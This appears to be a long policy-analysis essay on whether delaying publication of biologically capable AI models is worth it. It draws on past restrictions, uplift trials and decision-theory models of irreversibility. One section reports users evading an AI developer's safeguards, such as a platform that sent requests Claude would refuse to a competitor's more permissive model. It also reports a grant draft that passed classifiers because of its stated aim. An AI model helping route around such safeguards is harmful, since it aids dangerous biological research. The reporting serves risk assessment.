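The US pause on gain-of-function funding ended for a different reason. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 because the health department had a new process for reviewing proposals, not because they had found the experiments safe.

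A temporary hold can still be worse than no hold if it overruns. Suppose the later benefit of 40 in the laboratory example arrives evenly over four years, after which the model is obsolete. A hold planned for one year would then be worth less than publishing immediately if it overran by more than about 1.4 years. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years, and a hold of that length would overrun by more than two.

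The restriction also came back. In May 2025 Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding of such research and keeps the suspension of potentially dangerous work in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broadly defined research would impede the response to future outbreaks. The 2026 policy is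 stricter than the earlier pause, which an observer in 2018 could have cited as evidence that such restrictions are temporary.

The European Union's rules on genetically modified crops have lasted much longer. They date from 1990, and between 1998 and 2004 the EU approved no new modified products. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research by more than 500 groups, which had found that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. Yet farmers in the EU still grow only one modified crop commercially, a maize that the EU approved in 1998. Many voters opposed the crops, and national governments repeatedly failed to reach the majority needed to approve one. In 2015 a new law let each country ban cultivation, and more than half of them soon did. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the restrictions also covered crops made with newer gene-editing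 methods. Negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules only in December 2025.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, lasted the shortest time of the five. It required developers to report on the training and testing of very large models, with a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump had campaigned against the order as an obstacle to innovation, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, though no new finding about biological risk prompted the decision.

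Being able to revoke a rule this easily is useful only if the government waits for evidence before doing so. Suppose the laboratory's hold ended in the same way, with the laboratory publishing after a year regardless of the test results. Holding would then be worth 15 instead of 38. If the chance of the hold ending this way is more than about 57 per cent, the laboratory would do better to publish at once, because holding would delay the benefits for tests it would probably ignore.

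The EU has also loosened its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, by delaying some of its requirements. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had asked two standards bodies to produce technical standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stated reasons are the missing standards, delays in setting up national authorities and the resulting increase in costs; the EU had not learned that the systems were safer than it thought.

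White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the proposal to 19 November 2025 and the regulation's entry into force to 27 July 2026. Eight months is quick for European legislation, but the regulation took effect only six days before the deadline it postponed. Companies that had prepared in good time had already spent money on compliance, and the postponement could recover little of it, so a late repeal can leave almost as much sunk cost as no repeal.

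The EU's retreat was only partial. The same regulation banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, and the duties of general-purpose model developers, which cover biological risk, have applied since August 2025. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and thinks the changes are more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time.

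### Why some rules were easier to loosen

The five cases differ in who had the power to loosen the rule and whether evidence about the danger led them to do so.

| Restriction | Time until first loosened | Who could loosen it | Was reassuring evidence a main cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | 2.5 years | The NIH | Yes |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | 3.2 years | White House and health department | No |
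| EU rules on modified crops | About 35 years, for gene-edited plants | EU institutions and national governments | Partly |
| US executive order on AI | Under 15 months | The president | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk requirements | 2 years | EU institutions and national governments | No |

The three American restrictions were executive measures, so officials could loosen them or replace them with stricter ones without new legislation. The European crop rules were legislation, but that alone does not explain why they lasted, because the AI Act went through the same institutions, which amended it within eight months.

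A better explanation is what would have happened if nobody had acted. Farmers could not plant a modified crop without a new approval, so deadlock kept the restriction in place. With the AI Act, deadlock would have meant that expensive requirements took effect on a fixed date without the standards companies needed to meet them. Legislators therefore had a deadline, and companies had a strong reason to press for relief. The crops also had fewer influential supporters in Europe, since shoppers saw little benefit in them.

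Evidence seems to have mattered less than either of these. Reassuring research accumulated on both recombinant DNA and modified crops, but only the recombinant DNA rules changed quickly. In the other three cases, the authorities loosened the restriction without learning that the danger was small. This is a problem for anyone who uses quasi-option value to justify a restriction, because the calculation assumes evidence will determine whether the restriction ends.

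These cases cannot supply a value for *e*. Counting only the crop rules as entrenched gives a rate of one in five. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 72 per cent, which extends far below and far above the laboratory's limit of 34 per cent. They are not a random sample, since all five are well known, some of them because they were repealed or lasted so long. The classification is also debatable, because the gain-of-function restriction came back.

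The cases are more useful for comparing one proposed restriction with another. A laboratory's managers can end its own hold whenever they choose and usually have a commercial reason to do so, so the greater danger is probably that they publish before the tests are finished. An agency guideline that experts review regularly resembles the recombinant DNA rules. A law that forbids publication of any biological model until several governments approve it would resemble the crop rules, and an analyst should assume a much higher chance of entrenchment unless the law has an expiry date.

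## Estimating what waiting would teach, and how soon

To estimate quasi-option value, an analyst has to forecast what people will learn during a delay, how soon, and at what risk.

Information about AI and biological risk comes from four sources. Some comes over time as developers release new models. Researchers can learn more by running experiments, and developers can learn more by monitoring how people use the models they host. The rest comes from incidents, such as attacks, accidents and foiled plots.

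### What time alone reveals

Waiting mainly shows what new models can do, and recently they have improved faster than experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. They predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

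Decision-makers who wait will also learn how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 5 per cent chance if it is rapid. These figures cover all risks from AI, not only biological ones. A laboratory that holds back a model for one year will see only part of the progress up to 2030.

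An AI developer takes little risk by waiting for such news while it keeps its model's weights private, but a government that waits accepts whatever developers publish in the meantime. Test scores also don't measure whether a person could turn a model's advice into laboratory work, so finding out requires an experiment.

### The largest laboratory trial

The largest such experiment is the eight-week Active Site trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions without protocols or human guidance, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models had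 no safety classifiers to block dangerous requests. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. Active Site also published the success rates for each task.

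| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the difference for growing cells came close, and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached the step in 21 cases. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.6.

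The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one. They planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

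These figures can be used as the sensitivity of the tests in the laboratory example. In that example, waiting a year was worthwhile only if the tests caught at least 43 per cent of dangerous models. The threshold rose to about 52 per cent if the tests also wrongly flagged one safe model in twenty, the rate a conventional significance test allows. A trial of this size is therefore worth a year's delay if a model becomes dangerous only when it triples a novice's odds, but not if it becomes dangerous when it doubles them.

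### Better answers on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as philosophy and English alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did the coding tasks either with AI or without it.

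AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison may overstate the novices' ability. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help.

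The two experiments used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models cannot explain why the results differ. They differ partly because laboratory work takes practice. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models also gave many wrong answers about which DNA fragments to use, and beginners had trouble spotting the errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it.

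Zhang and colleagues found one exception that suggests where AI helps with computer-based tasks. In a long virology exercise, novices had statistically similar scores with AI (53 per cent) and without it (58 per cent). Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the advantage of using AI to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is less reliable than the others.

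An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory is too small to settle the matter. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The results favoured the group with AI but were not statistically significant.

### What the trials leave out about skilled people

A malicious user may already be a trained biologist, and the novice trials provide little evidence about how much AI would help such a person. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so their results do not show whether a novice could carry out a whole project alone.

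A hypothetical project with ten steps that must all succeed shows why skill matters. A novice with a 50 per cent chance at each step will finish about 0.1 per cent of projects, or 0.6 per cent if AI raises that chance to 60 per cent. A skilled person with a 90 per cent chance at each step will finish about 35 per cent of projects, or 60 per cent if AI raises that chance to 95 per cent. The skilled person gains much more from a smaller improvement at each step, but there are far more novices.

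Tests of skilled people have so far been written exercises. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4, access to the model raised the accuracy of biologists with doctorates by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students by 0.25 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic ran a newer test, with 33 participants, for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios, and those with AI scored 0.64 on average, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors judged no plan fully workable.

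No one seems to have published a laboratory trial with experienced biologists yet, or a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. One of that trial's senior authors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says trials with experts are harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the work is new. Such trials also need stricter oversight, because the participants might produce something dangerous. An AI developer that withholds a model mainly because of what experts could do with it should therefore not expect a good answer about that risk within a year unless someone has already started a trial.

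### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

The Active Site trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. According to METR, developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was under way.

Claude Opus 4 was among the models that participants used. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its evaluations clearly showed Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company can no longer give that assurance for its current models. The most reassuring trial result therefore concerns models that at least one developer already considered fairly safe, and it leaves the question open for their successors.

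How much this matters depends on the decision. A laboratory that holds back one model can run a trial on that model, but a government writing a rule for next year's models has to rely on evidence about last year's, as does a laboratory that waits for somebody else's trial.

Suppose the laboratory in the example waits a year for a published trial of older models. The trial detects 80 per cent of the dangers those models had, but none that come from abilities developers have added since. If half of all dangerous models are dangerous because of newer abilities, the trial's effective sensitivity is 40 per cent. Quasi-option value then falls from 18.4 to 9.2, which is less than the 10 lost by waiting. The wait is worthwhile only if newer abilities account for less than about 46 per cent of the dangerous cases.

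### What faster tests would add

A faster test is more likely to be about the right model, and less benefit is lost during the delay. This table shows what share of dangerous models a test must catch to justify the delay in the laboratory example, assuming that the first-year benefit of 10 arrives evenly over the year.

| Length of the test | No false alarms | One safe model in ten flagged |
|---|---|---|
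| One year | 43% | 60% |
| Six months | 22% | 41% |
| Three months | 11% | 31% |
| Two weeks | 2% | 23% |

A two-week test that raises no false alarms can be worth running even if it misses nearly every dangerous model. False alarms matter more for quick tests, because withholding a safe model by mistake forfeits its benefits however short the test was.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for AI models, are the obvious quick test. SecureBio used several to assess a model before its release, and the model beat every other one SecureBio had tested on the Virology Capabilities Test. On two other benchmarks, only Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 did better, and only on the questions they agreed to answer. They refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions, so an evaluator who counted refusals as wrong answers would have mistaken their safeguards for a lack of ability.

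Benchmarks used to be good at ruling out danger, because a model that scored worse than experts probably could not replace them. METR's essay points out that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. A laboratory that treats "better than experts" as the danger sign will therefore flag nearly every new model, including safe ones.

The essay proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using benchmarks for the models released in between. Finding people who can run trials well is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is cheap.

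This plan lets developers release models before the next trial finishes. The essay accepts that only if a release is meaningfully reversible. Publishing weights is not, so in that case the trial has to come first.

### Misuse found by watching users

Anthropic learned of the five biology cases it disclosed in September only because people were using its models. In May one of its classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Investigators traced the request to a platform that supplied AI models to dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its services. When Claude would have refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

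In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Classifiers on the stronger models kept all the work on weaker models, and Anthropic believes those models gave only limited help. In a third case, a customer of a reseller used the newer Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

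The novice trials could not have revealed any of this, because they measure what recruited participants can do with a model when asked to try. In the September cases, trained scientists, some with links to military or state institutions, went to considerable trouble to use American models for research with dangerous applications.

The cases are weaker evidence about how likely an attack is. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of repeated evasion of its controls. People outside the company cannot calculate a rate from five selected cases, and no one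 knows how many cases it missed.

Anthropic concludes that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Anthropic sells access to closed models and so benefits from this conclusion, but the evidence supports part of it. A filter that checks each request separately cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone who intends harm, because both may ask the same question.

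The drawback of learning this way is that users received real help before Anthropic stopped them. Monitoring also misses some activity. Anthropic could not see the content of the platform's requests, because the platform used a service that retained no data, and it could not see the requests sent to a competitor at all. Whether it is better to learn by waiting or by releasing is a separate theoretical question, but a laboratory can clearly learn things from a year of managed access that it would not learn by keeping the model in storage.

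### Why years without an attack prove little

Nobody has yet caused an epidemic with the help of AI. People who doubt the danger often cite this, but a simple calculation shows that it is weak evidence for their view.

Suppose an analyst considers two possibilities equally likely. In one, the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3 per cent, and in the other AI has raised it to 1.5 per cent. These are the median expert estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, for the baseline and for a world in which AI matches the best virology team. After *n* years without such an epidemic, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the higher risk is the true one:

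0.985^*n* / (0.985^*n* + 0.997^*n*)

After one quiet year the probability falls from 50 per cent to 49.7 per cent, and after ten it is still 47 per cent. It takes about 57 quiet years to fall to one in three. A quiet year is so likely under both possibilities that it hardly helps to distinguish between them.

The real evidence is even weaker, because the quiet years so far mostly involved less capable models. By the same calculation, if a government restricts AI models and ten years pass without an epidemic, that gives supporters of the restriction almost no evidence that it worked.

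A single epidemic in the first year would raise the probability that the higher risk estimate is correct from 50 to 83 per cent. That would change many decisions, but only after the irreversible outcome had occurred, and investigators might spend years arguing about whether AI had played any part.

Events that happen more often are a better source of information. Suppose people make an average of one serious attempt at misuse a year if the risk is low and five if it is high, and developers detect every attempt. One year without a detected attempt would then reduce the probability that the risk is high from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. If developers detected only a tenth of attempts, that probability would fall only to 40 per cent. A government with good monitoring can therefore learn more in a year than it would by waiting decades to see whether an attack occurs.

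### How far findings move the experts

Surveys give some idea of how much a new finding would change experts' minds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site trial's results: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40 per cent.

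The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, a small change given that the results had surprised most of them.

Parry and colleagues then asked about a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded and 5 per cent of the internet group did, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent.

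Applying these ratios to the laboratory example gives a rough value for a repeat trial, although the forecasters were judging the risk to the world, not the danger of one model. The smaller of the two alarming results would raise the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 12 per cent. The laboratory would then withhold the weights and avoid an expected loss of about 18. If there is a one in ten chance of that result, the trial has a quasi-option value of 1.8, far below the 10 lost by waiting a year. Because the possible later estimates must average today's 5 per cent, the chance of that result cannot be higher than 43 per cent, and even at 43 per cent the value would be only 7.9.

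The larger result would raise the estimate to about 22 per cent and save the laboratory about 68. Waiting a year would then be worthwhile if the chance of such a result were above about 15 per cent. The forecasters expected a much smaller result, with a median forecast for the AI group of 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030.

The experts' record is a reason not to rely too heavily on those forecasts. They expected too much of AI in the laboratory trial and too little on the virology test. They may also draw a different conclusion from a finding than they said they would. In the 2025 survey, the median expert said that the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best virology team. AI had already done so when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group, yet that group's median estimate was still 0.3 per cent, even with a slightly broader definition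 of an outbreak. Perhaps the second group knew that good test scores might not mean much for laboratory work, or perhaps the first had overstated how much such a score should change their estimate.

National security experts sound more worried than the forecasters. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a September survey of more than 100 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that somebody will develop a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. This does not contradict the forecasters, since a risk can rise meaningfully and remain well below 1 per cent a year.

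Findings about safeguards could matter as much as findings about uplift. The 2025 panel also estimated the yearly risk of an epidemic if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put it at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A year spent testing whether such measures work could therefore change a decision about managed access, even without new findings about novices. It would be less useful in deciding whether to publish the weights, because the lower estimate assumes that developers keep them private.

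## Checking whether the prospect of learning favours caution

Expecting good evidence does not always justify holding back. The irreversibility effect holds in the laboratory example because publishing the weights is all or nothing and permanent. In some other decisions, expecting to learn is a reason to do more now. The effect can also fail in practice if another developer publishes an equivalent model, if the danger can be discovered only by using the model, or if nobody would act on the findings.

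### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision-makers who start with the same beliefs but expect different amounts of information. Each makes a first choice, *x*₁, then sees some evidence, revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule and makes a second choice, *x*₂. The payoff, *U*, depends on both choices and on an unknown fact, *z*, such as whether a model is dangerous. If ξ stands for the revised probabilities of the possible values of *z*, the best expected payoff still available is:

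J(*x*₁, ξ) = max over *x*₂ of Σ ξᵢ U(*x*₁, *x*₂, *z*ᵢ)

The first choice may limit which values of *x*₂ are possible. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J, meaning how much J changes when *x*₁ rises slightly, and how that slope varies with the beliefs ξ:

- If the slope is concave in ξ, better information lowers the best *x*₁ or leaves it unchanged.
- If the slope is convex in ξ, better information raises the best *x*₁ or leaves it unchanged.
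- If it is neither, the direction depends on the particular evidence expected.

This again follows from Jensen's inequality. Better evidence moves beliefs further from where they started, and spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers its average output. If *x*₁ is the amount released, each further unit is then worth less, so the decision-maker should release less.

With only two options, the difference between publishing and holding takes the place of the slope. If the laboratory will put the chance of danger at *p* after a year, publishing now is better than holding by:

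10 + min(0, 40 − 500*p*)

This is flat until *p* reaches 8 per cent and then falls, so it is concave. If the laboratory learns nothing, *p* stays at 5 per cent and publishing is better by 10. Perfect tests move *p* to either 0 or 100 per cent, and publishing is then worse by 13 on average. Epstein proves that the effect always holds when the choice is all or nothing and one option is completely irreversible, because information is useless to someone who has already taken that option.

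The effect also holds in Epstein's example of a planner who can pave any share of a region's farmland for highways, because today's paving affects later welfare only by limiting how much farmland can remain. If the first choice also changes later payoffs directly, the effect is not guaranteed.

### A counterexample with a hosted model

The result can also fail when development is partly reversible. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler, 2002) considers development that people can undo at a constant cost per unit. The slope is then neither concave nor convex, so the prospect of learning may favour either more development or less.

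Hosted models can have this structure. Suppose the laboratory can launch a hosted model now or wait a year. The benefits and harms are the same as in the base example, but the chance of danger is 20 per cent. If the laboratory launches now, it can withdraw the model after a year, before any harm occurs, by paying customers 20 in compensation. If it waits, it can still decide not to launch, and it will owe no compensation.

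| | Learns nothing | Learns the truth after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10 − 20 = −10 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (10 − 20) = 38 |
| Wait a year | 0 | 0.8 × 40 = 32 |

A laboratory that expects to learn nothing should wait, because the model is too risky to leave running and withdrawing it costs more than the first year brings in. A laboratory that expects to learn the truth should launch, because it has an 80 per cent chance of never having to withdraw the model. Here, the prospect of learning favours launching, the choice that is harder to reverse, for any withdrawal cost between 10 and 50.

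The example assumes that hosting does no harm in the first year. If the expected loss in that year were more than 6, waiting would again be better. An analyst should suspect this kind of failure when the supposedly irreversible option has a known and moderate exit cost. The remedy is to include that cost in the calculation instead of treating the option as permanent. This remedy does not apply to published weights, because they cannot be recalled.

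### Harm that builds up

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a product that may be toxic, where the damage depends on total consumption over time. Scientists will learn more about the toxicity before people decide how much to consume later. The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much people should consume now.

People who expect to learn can consume more later if the product proves fairly safe and less if it proves harmful. This makes the future look better on average, so they have less reason to make sacrifices now. But their later consumption will also depend more on what they learn, which makes the future less certain. People who are prudent, in the economist's sense that they save more when their future income is uncertain, will respond by consuming less now.

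Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function *v*, which gives the value people place on each level of consumption. Its curvature gives the usual measure of absolute risk aversion, and its third derivative enters the measure of absolute prudence:

A = −*v*″ / *v*′ and P = −*v*‴ / *v*″

Gollier and colleagues show that better information reduces consumption now if P is at least 2A, and increases it if P is at most 2A. This holds if the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes.

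Power utility is *v*(*w*) = *w*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), where *w* is consumption and γ is relative risk aversion. It gives A = γ/*w* and P = (γ + 1)/*w*, so P is at least 2A only if γ is 1 or less. For power utility, the result covers risks of any size. When γ is exactly 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel out and learning makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be why learning hardly mattered in several climate models that use logarithmic utility.

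Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition is hard to apply. For most utility functions outside the power family and its close relatives, there is no general answer, because some kinds of evidence would favour more caution and others less.

When P is at least 2A, an irreversibility constraint strengthens the case for caution. The constraint is that people cannot remove the toxic product faster than it decays. In a numerical example, γ is 0.5 and the evidence will move the odds between two levels of damage from 50:50 to either 70:30 or 30:70. The prospect of that evidence reduces the best first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and to less than 2 with it. When γ is 2, the prospect of learning raises first-period consumption if there is no constraint. With the constraint, slightly better evidence can raise or lower it, depending on how good the evidence already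 is.

### Why learning can favour less caution on climate

Economists have applied the irreversibility effect to climate change, where harm accumulates. Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. When they added learning to an existing empirical model, they found that, surprisingly, for most parameter values governments should cut emissions less now if they expect to learn more about the damage.

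A government that emitted too much can usually respond to bad news by cutting emissions more sharply later. The irreversibility constraint matters only if the news is so bad that the government would want to emit less than nothing, which Gollier and colleagues consider rather unlikely. If the constraint rarely applies, the irreversibility effect is weak and the other effects of learning determine the result.

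Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, adds an opposing irreversibility, that money spent on pollution controls cannot be recovered. In his model, as Gollier and colleagues describe it, society must control at least as much pollution in the second period as in the first. If pollution turns out to be less harmful than expected, society cannot cut back, so the prospect of learning is a reason to invest less at first. This does not always mean doing nothing, since *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

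For AI, a useful check is whether bad news would make decision-makers want to take back what they had already allowed. A government that limits the number of users of a hosted model can usually respond to bad news by lowering the limit, so expecting to learn more is a weak reason for a strict limit today, although the risk in the meantime may still justify one. If the weights have been published, bad news would make the government want fewer copies than are already in circulation, but it cannot reduce the number. The climate results are therefore a better argument against heavy early spending on controls for hosted models than against withholding weights.

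### How often the effect fails

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the effect holds more widely than this literature implies, because the condition on prudence is sufficient for it but not necessary.

Both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. Epstein's theorem shows that if the slope is neither concave nor convex, the prospect of some evidence will favour more caution and the prospect of other evidence will favour less. Gollier and colleagues want a condition that guarantees the direction for any evidence, whereas an analyst with one decision and one planned test needs to know the direction only for that test.

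Narain and colleagues concede that the effect fails in another of Epstein's examples, where a person divides their wealth between spending and saving over three periods. Spending is irreversible, yet someone who expects to learn about the return on later savings may spend more now. In simulations that separated risk aversion from unwillingness to shift consumption between periods, the second caused the failure. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up discounted benefits regardless of how evenly they arrive, so Narain and colleagues expect the effect to hold there.

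That is reassuring for the publication decision. But the hosted-model example also simply adds up benefits, and the effect fails there because launching is only partly irreversible. Another part of their defence relies on a new definition of flexibility. In Epstein's example of a firm that buys machinery before it hires workers, they define the most flexible amount of machinery as the amount that allows the widest range of output. The effect then holds, but partly because of this definition.

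Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, conclude that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for higher or lower emissions today, and that the answer depends on the specific costs and benefits over time. An analyst can examine these without measuring anyone's prudence. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, likewise calculate the correction for learning as the value of information after one choice minus its value after the other.

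In the base example, information is worth 23 after holding and nothing after publishing. In the hosted-model example, it is worth 32 after waiting and 48 after launching, which is why learning favoured the launch.

The base example assumes that information has no use after publication, but it may still have some, because governments that learn a public model is dangerous can prepare vaccines or tighten the screening of DNA orders. If a warning let them reduce the harm from 500 to 400, the information would be worth 0.05 × 100, or 5. Publishing now would then be worth 30, and the advantage of waiting would fall from 13 to 8. If a warning let them prevent more than 52 per cent of the harm, the laboratory should publish now.

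### When another developer may publish first

Waiting preserves the laboratory's choice, but the choice may lose its value. Suppose there is a probability *q* that another developer publishes an equivalent model by the end of the year. The public then gets the later benefits and harms whatever the laboratory does, with an expected value of 15. Holding with perfect tests is worth:

38(1 − *q*) + 15*q* = 38 − 23*q*

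Quasi-option value is now 23(1 − *q*). Waiting still loses the first-year benefit of 10, so it is worse than publishing when *q* exceeds 13/23, or about 0.57. This threshold falls to about 0.46 if the tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models, and to about 0.28 if they catch 60 per cent.

Only dangerous releases count towards *q*. If every competitor ran equally good tests and withheld the models that failed, a competitor's release would bring benefits sooner and do no harm. An analyst should therefore estimate how likely another developer is to publish an equivalent model if the model is dangerous.

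Casper and colleagues cite a lag of 6 to 12 months for open-weight models behind closed ones. If the laboratory's model is level with the best closed models when the wait begins, an open equivalent is therefore likely within the year. In that case, *q* is probably well above 0.57, unless other developers would detect the danger and hold back.

The gap in biology may be smaller, since gpt-oss-120b scored close to OpenAI's best closed model on biological tests in 2025. Closed models have advanced since then, so this comparison doesn't show the gap at the end of 2026. The tests also covered written answers, not laboratory results. Some design tools, such as Evo 2, have no lag because anyone can already download them.

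These figures describe general abilities, so they are a poor guide to a model whose danger comes from something rare. If the laboratory trained its model on experimental data that nobody else has, *q* could be far lower than the overall lag suggests. Before claiming quasi-option value, the laboratory should compare its model with the best open ones on the abilities that cause concern. It should also count the developers who could match those abilities within the year and check whether they usually publish.

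A shorter wait makes it less likely that another developer will publish before the tests finish, but one could still publish afterwards. If the tests find a danger after three months and the laboratory withholds the weights, another developer may publish an equally dangerous model six months later. The laboratory would then have only postponed the harm. The formula for *q* is too favourable to waiting if it ignores these later releases.

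One answer is for the developers who could build an equivalent model to hold back together, which would lower *q* directly. This is difficult without a government or a binding agreement. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, or where pollution is global. A similar problem arises here because a developer that waits bears much of the burden, while everyone shares the reduction in risk.

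### What a delay is worth if release is certain

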